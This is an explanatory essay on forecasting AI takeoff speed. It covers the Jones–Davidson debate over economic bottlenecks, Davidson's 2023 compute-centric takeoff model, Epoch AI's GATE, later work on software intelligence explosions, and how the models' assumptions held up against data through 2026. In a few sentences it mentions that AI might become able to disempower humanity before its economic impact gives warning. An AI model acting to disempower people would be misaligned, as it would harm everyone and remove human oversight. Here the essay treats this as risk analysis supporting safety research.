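Jones's main objection was that the tasks an economy does badly limit its output the most. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity gains like this made food cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar had improved by more than 30% a year for decades without accelerating overall growth. If AI drove every car, people still wouldn't arrive much sooner, because speed and traffic would still limit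 travel. Scientific research has similar limits, since testing a new theory may require an experiment that takes years to build. Jones also expected displaced professionals to resist, and governments to protect them.

Davidson answered that AI could greatly raise living standards before it ran into these limits. Some people already consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average was about $10,000. Raising everyone to the higher level within 18 years would mean 30% annual growth without any new kinds of product. Jones pointed out that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and Davidson hadn't explained how AI would solve those problems.

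They then tried to calculate the effect of a bottleneck. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks and can't do the rest. Jones said income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would rise fourfold. The difference comes from the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole economy. If *f* is the share of those tasks and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by

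(1/*f*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Davidson used an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of ⅔, which gives a fourfold gain in output (2² = 4). Jones's figure requires a σ of about 0.37. If the workers whose tasks AI took over could all move to the remaining half, output would double again, raising the gain to eightfold for Davidson and threefold for Jones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones's implied value is somewhat below that range, but those estimates are for substitution between capital and labour, which may differ from substitution between tasks.

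Whether a fourfold gain counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Over five years it means annual growth of 32%, but over thirty years less than 5%. Jones and Davidson disagreed less by the end than their first exchanges suggested. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were limited to services that needed no new infrastructure. A decade of 30% growth would multiply output by almost 14, more than enough for a takeoff.

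### Later work on bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. They judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. For example, they doubted that regulation would hold for decades, because smugglers had defeated Britain's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI could do nearly all economic tasks. Open Philanthropy supported their work, so it isn't a fully independent check on Davidson's report.

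Their calculations allow displaced workers to move to other tasks, which simplifies the gain from partial automation to (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)). If AI can do all but a quarter of tasks and σ is only ⅓, output rises eightfold. If it can do all but a tenth and σ is ½, output rises a hundredfold. These are one-time gains, and they assume that AI's output on the automated tasks is practically unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that the world's computers at the time could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, so the full gains would require far more hardware.

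Research since 2025 has focused on the tasks that would remain for humans. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines economies in which at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power, so human labour stays necessary. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that requires human oversight prevents growth from becoming infinite.

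That argument rules out infinite growth but still allows an enormous takeoff. With *f* at 1% and σ at ⅓, a value that makes bottlenecks severe, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a thousandfold increase in output. Output could therefore double about ten times before the need for oversight stopped its growth. A small bottleneck limits a takeoff much more if AI's output on the other tasks is also limited, or if automation takes many decades.

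*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also reports a far lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu (2025), who expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. His estimate is evidence against large early effects, but it assumes a single decade of partial automation and doesn't cover a case in which AI could replace workers in nearly every task.

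Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model AI that can automate both production and research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, human labour improves slowly, so the tasks that still need it hold back growth even as automation spreads. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also reviews another 2026 model, in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Growth therefore depends crucially on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated, and both models allow that to happen smoothly.

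*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. For acceleration to continue, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. It must also become more efficient, so that developers can run more automated researchers, much as population growth once supplied more human ones. For each requirement, the paper measures how many times progress doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth eventually slows if the number for the tighter constraint stays below 1, but even a gradual rise past 1 switches the long-run path from slowing to accelerating.

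## The 2023 model that made takeoff speed a result

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, Davidson tried to estimate how long AI would take to replace human workers. He kept the central premise of Cotra's biological anchors report, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms and that better algorithms reduce this amount. Unlike her model, his also accounts for AI systems short of AGI doing part of the world's work, including some AI research.

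Epoch AI programmed the equations as the Full Takeoff Model and put it online, where anyone can change the inputs. Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main inputs and fifty additional ones and calls each an educated guess at best.

### A scale for partial automation

Cotra had avoided measuring AI ability because there is no agreed scale for it. Davidson measured it by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. When a plumber diagnoses a leak and decides what to do about it, that counts as cognitive work, but the purely physical part of the job doesn't.

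AI can "readily" perform a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use AI for it and could do so within a year if they prioritised this. To *automate* the task, organisations also need enough computers to replace everyone who does it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email: if people write a billion emails a day, AI systems have automated email only when they can write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Computers for running AI rarely ran short in the simulations, so this extra condition usually changed the results by less than a year.

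Davidson's main measure of takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. He admitted that 20% was fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and workers received about half of it, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. The AI market was worth at most about $100 billion in 2023, so Davidson inferred that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks.

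The share is hard to measure in practice, and the 2020 weights leave out kinds of work that arise later. But the scale gave Davidson a way to describe AI that was partway to AGI.

### How wide is the gap?

The *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with 10³² FLOP for the weaker system and 10³⁶ for AGI, both assuming 2020 algorithms. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

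His evidence gave different estimates of the gap. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. People whose brains are 10% bigger score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times bigger might add 120 points, though that extrapolation may not be reliable. A model ten times bigger needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so the gap would be only two orders of magnitude.

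Cotra's horizon lengths could make the gap wider. If AI can learn a fifth of tasks from feedback that comes after ten seconds, but must wait a month for feedback on the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. But the gap could be narrower if companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, because an AI might then need to be almost capable of the whole job before anyone could readily use it. At most, these arguments show that four orders is a reasonable middle value.

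### The feedback loop

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Cotra modeled software and hardware progress as functions of time. In Davidson's model, both improve in response to research, and each further improvement takes more research than the last. He estimated from historical data that doubling cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, while doubling cumulative spending on software research doubles software quality about 1.25 times.

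As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which speeds up progress by attracting investment and automating some of the research. Davidson assumed that the world would "wake up" to AI's potential when it could automate about 6% of tasks. Spending on hardware research would then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and developers would quickly devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to the largest training run. Davidson used the same bottleneck formula as in his exchange with Benjamin Jones to estimate that automating half of the research tasks would multiply the work done by between two and eight. AI also raises world output, which gives developers more money to spend.

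Better software, cheaper chips and larger budgets then raise effective compute faster, AI takes over more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

### Crossing four orders of magnitude

Davidson first estimated how long developers would take to cross the gap if they used their AI systems only for demonstrations. Effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

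To add feedback, suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI automate another 20% of tasks, and that progress speeds up in inverse proportion to the share of tasks left for people. When people still do half the tasks, progress is twice as fast, and when they do a tenth, it is ten times as fast. Davidson used a toy model of this kind to explain the behaviour of his full one. With his best-guess gap, it gives these times:

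| Effective compute (2020 FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can automate | Years at constant growth | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³³ | 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 8 | 3.2 |

During the first tenfold increase, people do 70% of the tasks on average, so it takes 1.4 years instead of two. During the last, they do only 10%, so it takes about ten weeks. The process is continuous, but AI takes over the last fifth of tasks seven times faster than it took over the second fifth.

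The total is close to Davidson's published median of about three years, partly by luck. His full model includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy model ignores. With the same gap of four orders of magnitude, the full model gives about twelve years without automation and five with it, so feedback again makes takeoff about two and a half times faster. The published median is three years rather than five because of how Davidson handled his uncertainty about the inputs.

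Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs and redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many wide gaps, because if AGI is fairly easy to train and the gap is wide, AI capable of 20% of tasks should already exist. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortened the median takeoff to about four years. It fell by roughly another year when he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, since AI would then already be speeding up research considerably by the time it could do 20% of all tasks. Like Cotra, he used AI's small economic role at the time as evidence about the future.

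### Which inputs matter

The simulations gave a wide range of takeoff times. The table also shows Davidson's results when he lowered the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, and his personal estimates, which adjust for factors the model left out.

| Percentile | Main simulations, years | Lower AGI requirement, years | Davidson's own view, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
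| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

When Davidson varied one input at a time, the compute needed for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap. If AGI takes little compute to train, the gap can't be very wide, and the largest training run will still use only a small part of the world's chips when AI can perform 20% of tasks. Developers can then cross much of the gap by using more chips. The next most important inputs were how much research slows down when many people work on it at once, and how much software improves for a given amount of research.

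Astral Codex Ten tried the online version and found that the date of AGI was easy to change but the acceleration before it was hard to remove. The acceleration disappeared when extra researchers added almost nothing, or when the tasks AI couldn't do held up all the others. It also disappeared under the "conservative" preset, even with those two inputs at their normal values. So the acceleration doesn't depend on one favorable assumption, but a combination of pessimistic ones can prevent it.

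The model also moved the median date of AGI to 2043, from the 2053 that Davidson gave for Cotra's framework with the same range of training requirements. He attributed about six years of the change to help from AI systems weaker than AGI and about two to faster growth in spending, while some other features of his model pushed the date later.

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer was suspicious of how well 2043 matched forecasters' opinions at the time, because forecasters might keep adjusting their inputs until the answer looked sensible. Adding feedback should have given an earlier date than Cotra's, but her revised median was already 2040, partly because Davidson's work had persuaded her. The reviewer trusted the takeoff result more because there was no popular opinion for it to match.

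### Smooth response is still an assumption

Davidson estimated the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolated between them. His model therefore assumes that every increase in effective compute lets AI do a few more tasks. It calculates how long takeoff lasts but can't test whether AI abilities will jump. The sudden "wake-up" of investors is the one deliberate break in its trends, and Davidson said he had simply estimated how investment would change before and after it.

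A narrow gap makes takeoff fast without any jump. Davidson estimated that growing investment alone would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years, and that feedback of the usual strength would reduce this to about one. But if the requirement for AGI stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a narrower gap also delays AGI. AI capable of 20% of tasks then needs 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³², so it starts to help with research later. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter in this way delayed AGI by about three years.

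A late jump in AI's abilities can make takeoff slower by Davidson's measure, even though most of the change comes at once. In the worked example, suppose AI stays at 20% of tasks until effective compute reaches 10³⁶ FLOP and then suddenly becomes able to do all of them. Research goes only 1.25 times faster than normal until then, so going from 20% to 100% takes 6.4 years, twice as long as in the smooth case. A long interval is therefore evidence of a gradual takeoff only if AI passes through the levels in between.

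A jump can also come from a new method that needs far less computation, as Yudkowsky expects. If developers discovered it soon after AI could perform 20% of tasks, takeoff might last months, no matter how wide Davidson's gap was. As Astral Codex Ten noted, this discovery could come at any level of compute, so modeling it as a narrow gap would misrepresent it.

Davidson considered a new version of the argument from human evolution. In this version, evolution had been selecting animals purely for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons. Then it happened to produce humans, who run slowly but go on to build cars and rockets. Christiano's reply about chimpanzees would no longer work, because evolution would have been selecting for speed when speed suddenly improved. Davidson thought such a history would be two or three times as likely in a world where a new technique could transform AI within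 months. But the history was hypothetical and a single case, so he changed his estimates only slightly.

He put the chance of a substantial jump around human level, meaning a single advance worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, at about 6%. In his personal estimates, he added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because of possible jumps. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, since developers would need time to gather data and put new systems to use. Together, these adjustments left his median almost unchanged but made both very short and very long takeoffs more likely.

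### Capabilities, impact and why speed matters

All these figures describe a takeoff in *capabilities*, meaning growth in what AI could do if people chose to use it. A takeoff in *impact* is growth in AI's actual effect on the world. A three-year takeoff in capabilities could lead to a slow takeoff in impact if regulators and cautious companies kept advanced AI out of most workplaces and relaxed their rules over several decades.

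The model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is ready. In its median results, the world economy is doubling every 21 years when AI is ten years from being able to automate everything, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, and about every eight months in the final year. Davidson thought these growth rates were too high. He guessed that if AI remained under human control, going from actual use in 20% of tasks to more than 95% would take around ten years.

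Davidson expected shorter delays in adopting new AI systems inside AI companies, where employees can use them without waiting for customers or regulators to accept them. AI could then greatly speed up AI research while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. He thought it plausible that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $10 trillion a year to world output. His equations include early economic impact, but he was much less confident that it would happen in time to serve as a warning.

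The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to care about takeoff speed. In a slower takeoff, people have longer to notice clear evidence that AI is dangerous, or simply that it will transform the world, and more of them will be paying attention. This evidence appears only once someone uses AI systems capable of producing it, so delays in deployment leave people less time to notice it.

Davidson also wanted time for alignment work, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He thought this work would be most useful on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to study them. A fast takeoff also makes one company or government more likely to gain a decisive advantage, because rivals have less chance to catch up if a leading developer goes from moderately useful AI to AGI in a few months.

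### GATE lets the economy choose its investment

Davidson's weakest assumptions about inputs concerned investment. Epoch AI replaced them in *GATE* (2025), which combines a model of AI development with a standard economic model of saving and investment. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much to consume and how much to spend on chips, AI research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize people's total benefit from consumption over time, giving less weight to benefits in the distant future. If compute will soon make AI much more productive, the planner invests more now, so the model doesn't need to assume a moment when investors recognize AI's potential.

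*GATE* also limits how quickly investment can become useful capital, because building chip factories and data centres in a hurry costs more than building them gradually. These costs make the inputs grow more smoothly, and the reason for the smoothness is clearer than in Cotra's extrapolated trends.

In the basic version, however, the planner knows in advance what every increase in compute will achieve. Real investors might wait for profitable products before paying for the next training run. Users can switch on an option in which investors are uncertain and revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expected this to moderate investment. Another option makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect the fact that private investors don't receive all its benefits.

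*GATE* keeps the assumption that AI capabilities increase smoothly with compute. More training compute gradually enables AI to do a larger share of a fixed list of tasks, and more compute for running AI provides more digital workers to do them. Epoch AI acknowledged that real tasks vary in ways this rule can't represent, and that the model leaves out data as a separate input. *GATE* also keeps the assumption of early economic impact, since output rises as AI takes over tasks. It is therefore more useful for studying how investors might respond to a gradual takeoff than for judging whether takeoff will be gradual.

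### Davidson's later work on software

Davidson is now at the research organisation Forethought, where he has concentrated on one part of the feedback loop, AI systems improving AI algorithms. In a *software intelligence explosion*, these improvements come faster and faster while the stock of computer chips stays roughly the same. In the 2023 report, he estimated about a 65% chance of a temporary software intelligence explosion.

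Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, separated feedback through software from feedback through chip design and production. They expected software to change fastest. Training a leading model takes about three months, whereas new chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years to build. Software research is also entirely virtual, and its tasks are less varied than those in chip design and production. A leading laboratory had only a few hundred people working on software, and AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions. The paper cited speculative estimates that this would initially make progress two to twenty times faster.

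They still expected a continuous transition, because AI would take over tasks gradually and each kind of feedback had built-in delays. But they thought the transition could last anywhere from months to decades. A software explosion could make the later changes in chip design and production much more sudden, because highly capable AI would already exist when those changes began.

This increases Davidson's concern about concentrated power. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by the same three authors, argued that an explosion confined to software would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while an explosion that also involved chip production would spread it across more countries and industries.

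Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered whether long training runs and expensive experiments would prevent such an explosion, and found possible ways around both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, thought the debate depended on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised. Economists designed the equations used in the debate for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply it many times within a few years. Nobody knows whether the equations would still work in those conditions.

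In his most recent paper, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson no longer assumes that one scale can describe AI's progress through all kinds of work. He expects AI to match human researchers at first by being faster, more numerous and better read, while still needing far more data than a person to learn something new. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so AI may become worse at research until it has produced some. Better training data will also be harder to make once AI can no longer learn from human experts.

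Davidson argues that these obstacles would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen each step by about the same factor. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. His argument depends on that factor staying constant. If it doubled at every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, all three steps would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration.

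Davidson takes a different obstacle more seriously and thinks it could very plausibly block a software explosion. Some algorithmic improvements work well only when developers also use more training compute, so past software progress may have depended heavily on growing hardware. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling software quality roughly doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort then yields more than one further doubling of software quality. The 2023 estimate was 1.25 doublings. If half of that depended on growing compute, the figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

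His order of events has also changed. In the 2023 model, AI takes over the general economy while it speeds up research. In his 2026 account, AI first matches human researchers, then improves rapidly inside a data centre, and only then learns most of the economy's other jobs. Capabilities can still rise smoothly, but most of the economic impact comes too late to give much warning.

### Extrapolating from coding tasks

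The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose contributors include Kokotajlo, bases its forecast on trends in AI's coding ability instead of using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long coding tasks can be, in the time a skilled person would take, before AI fails at them too often. The model extends the trend in this length until AI can replace an AI project's entire coding staff, allowing for changes in compute growth and for help from AI along the way. The forecasters had more evidence than Cotra because AI could already do useful programming, but they still had to guess what task length would be enough.

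They then model *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. AI could write code almost instantly and still make slow progress if it had too few chips to test its ideas, so choosing better experiments becomes more important. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, AI progress can keep accelerating even without more chips. If it doesn't, the acceleration may fade until developers get more compute.

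The model keeps a smooth response but now measures it by the length of coding tasks and the quality of research taste, instead of the share of the economy's work. It also allows growth in the inputs to slow as chips, money and energy run short. But it drops early impact from the calculation. It tracks AI research and only roughly converts the results into general abilities, and it doesn't model the automation of hardware research or the wider economy.

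With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because automated chip production and other effects missing from the model could speed up progress. His figures cover a different period from Davidson's, since they start when AI automates one profession and continue past AGI.

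The project's new model forecast the automation of coding about three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. Most of the change came from a different treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for dates because automated AI research is still poorly understood.

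## How the assumptions have fared since 2020

Cotra finished most of her draft in 2020. About six years of training runs, test results and business surveys now make it possible to check the assumptions behind her forecast dates, although nobody can score the dates themselves until transformative AI arrives.

### Inputs grew much faster than expected

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in February 2026 that Crox found the two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. The actual figure combines a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms with a yearly increase in computation that also happens to be 3.6-fold.

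Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately, though they overlooked that developers would also run each training job for longer. They greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to rise about 30% a year when it actually rose 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and the study's benchmark was by then an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and frontier models are used for the hard ones.

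The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by 11 orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3's training run and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Long-run trends in the earlier worked example | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | Expected rate, according to Astral Codex Ten | 20 | 2040 |
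| 8.3-fold | Expected rate with only the algorithms corrected | 12 | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold | Observed rate | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes eight of the nine years between the expected and observed rates. The expected rate is higher in the second row than in the first, probably because Cotra's spending curve rises fast early on.

These calculations leave out Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress, which is a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. At a threefold gain each year, algorithmic progress would reach that cap by 2026. If the cap held, any further progress would have to come from more computation, and the crossing would come in about 2035 instead of 2031.

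With his corrections, Crox got a date of around 2030 for AGI from Davidson's model, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. The new growth rates alone moved the online model's central date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which on Davidson's scale lowers the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The 2030 date therefore depends on his judgement of what those systems could do as well as on measured trends.

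### What the estimates of algorithmic progress measure

The threefold gain is very uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 and found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, covering all stages of training, was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher best guess of twentyfold, with a range from twofold to two-hundredfold. It covers *catch-up* progress, the fall in the computation needed to match what AI can already do. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the computation. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model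 to copy, so catch-up estimates probably overstate how fast they can progress.

If computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve twofold a year, the gap of 11 orders of magnitude closes in about 13 years. If algorithms improve fiftyfold a year, it closes in five. At the faster rate, a developer could have done the medium-horizon training run by about 2025. Nobody had produced a transformative model by then, so either the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress don't apply to frontier training or the medium-horizon anchor was too low.

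Ho also doubted that new algorithms explain most of the measured gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thought better training data accounted for much of the difference. Some algorithms also help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend lines from these experiments to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is far beyond the scales tested.

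Cotra and Davidson both multiplied computation by algorithmic efficiency as if the two grew independently. If they don't, the combined trend is less reliable than either trend suggests on its own, because a shortage of chips or money could slow both.

The estimates are also poor evidence that algorithms improve *smoothly*. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that software quality grows exponentially and depends only on the date, so his method would have fitted a smooth curve even if progress had been uneven. The evidence for smooth growth is better for computation, because researchers can estimate it from individual training runs.

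### Capability rose steadily, then faster

Davidson measured AI ability by the share of cognitive tasks AI could perform, which nobody can observe directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a substitute that combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), makes no assumption about how ability changes over time or with training compute, so a sudden jump in ability should show up in the index. An estimate that assumes a smooth trend could hide such a jump.

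The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can usually complete, began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year.

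A year after the pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the best model was only 7 points above the old trend, or a little less than a year ahead of it. Davidson's standard for a substantial jump is at least ten years of progress at once, which would be 80 points at the old rate. The largest step among the early record-setting reasoning models was the 6 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, or about nine months of progress at that rate.

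On the steeper line, AI still passes through every level of ability, but people have about half as long to study and adapt to each one. The change is therefore consistent with the smooth response assumption but makes a gradual takeoff somewhat less likely.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that ability responds smoothly to computation. It reports that each tenfold increase in training compute has gone with about 15 more points on the index, and that this gain has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute should add about 15 points a year, which is the rate Epoch AI observed after April 2024.

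That agreement may be partly luck. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which should have added 9 to 10 points a year before 2024 even without better algorithms, but the index rose by only about 8. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful in practice, so useful ability may not rise in a straight line even if the index does.

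METR's measurements have a different problem, which is that they become unreliable for long tasks. By early 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. In May 2026, METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could complete tasks that take people a week might therefore be hard to distinguish from one that could only complete two-day tasks, and a jump from one to the other could go unmeasured.

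### The 2026 argument over Cotra's record

Alexander concluded that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress had mostly proved correct. He saw only two departures from it in the history of AI. One was around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and Cotra's forecast already included it. The other was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he thought too small to count as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had predicted. But he thought Yudkowsky had a sound argument for an earlier date: either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or people would find something else first.

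Critics replied that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because Cotra's forecast depended on larger training runs and developers had found another way to turn computation into ability. Ho observed that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which supports the critics. Others answered that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so the new method provided perhaps two years of nearly free progress without changing the long-run trend.

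Both sides have a point, because they are describing different things. The method changed, but measured frontier performance improved faster without a sudden jump. This resembles Xu's suggestion in the 2021 debate that a new method can take over before the old one runs out. A smooth curve for AI as a whole is therefore little assurance that the next change of method will also be smooth, since the new method might start with a larger advantage.

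The critics also objected to giving Cotra credit for good structure when her answer was poor. An estimate built from several rough guesses can be useful if each is off by a factor of two and the errors partly cancel, but it fails if one guess is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. Averaging that guess with the others hides the problem.

In a reader comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of Cotra's comparisons between human designs and nature's would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. She therefore couldn't use them to determine how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020 in particular, but her model measured all later improvement from that year. Measuring that improvement accurately would not correct an error in her starting estimate, whether it was too pessimistic or too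 optimistic.

Alexander judged Cotra's date wrong by comparing it with forecasts made in 2026. Those forecasts mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and they also extend recent trends. Cotra clearly assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, but how far off her date is remains a prediction.

The smooth record is also only weak evidence against future jumps. If jumps occur at random about once a decade, there is a 55% chance of seeing none in six years. If they occur about once every fifty years, the chance is 89%. A reader who began by thinking these two rates equally likely would now give the lower rate a probability of 62%. And if a jump is most likely when AI first matches people at some crucial ability, as Yudkowsky argues, smooth progress before that point is even weaker evidence against one.

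### Little measured impact so far

The economic record fits the early impact assumption less well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year for either.

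Official statistics miss some of AI's benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Epoch AI's August 2026 report on an "Nvidia-sized hole" in the statistics argued that official figures understate American economic growth. But the correction is far too small to bring growth close to the 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

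AI companies are growing much faster than the firms that use their products. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. If an industry earning $100 billion a year kept growing at that rate, it would take a little over four years to reach $10 trillion, Davidson's figure for automating a fifth of cognitive work. The rate is unlikely to hold for that long, but the example shows why a small effect today can be followed soon by a very large one.

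AI companies have also shown that spending can grow before the economic impact does. The larger budgets in Cotra's and Davidson's reports seemed to require profitable earlier systems, but the companies have funded most of their expansion with outside investment instead of revenue. Investors who expect a breakthrough can therefore keep the inputs growing even if AI has not yet changed most workplaces. This also makes future spending less secure, because investors may stop funding it if the expected returns don't arrive.

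The weak economic effects don't settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because Christiano expects large effects only in the last several years before the strongest systems appear. If those years haven't begun, both men would expect roughly the survey's figures. The early impact assumption will be better tested if AI starts to perform something like a fifth of cognitive work. If the economy still barely changes then, Christiano's view will be much harder to defend.

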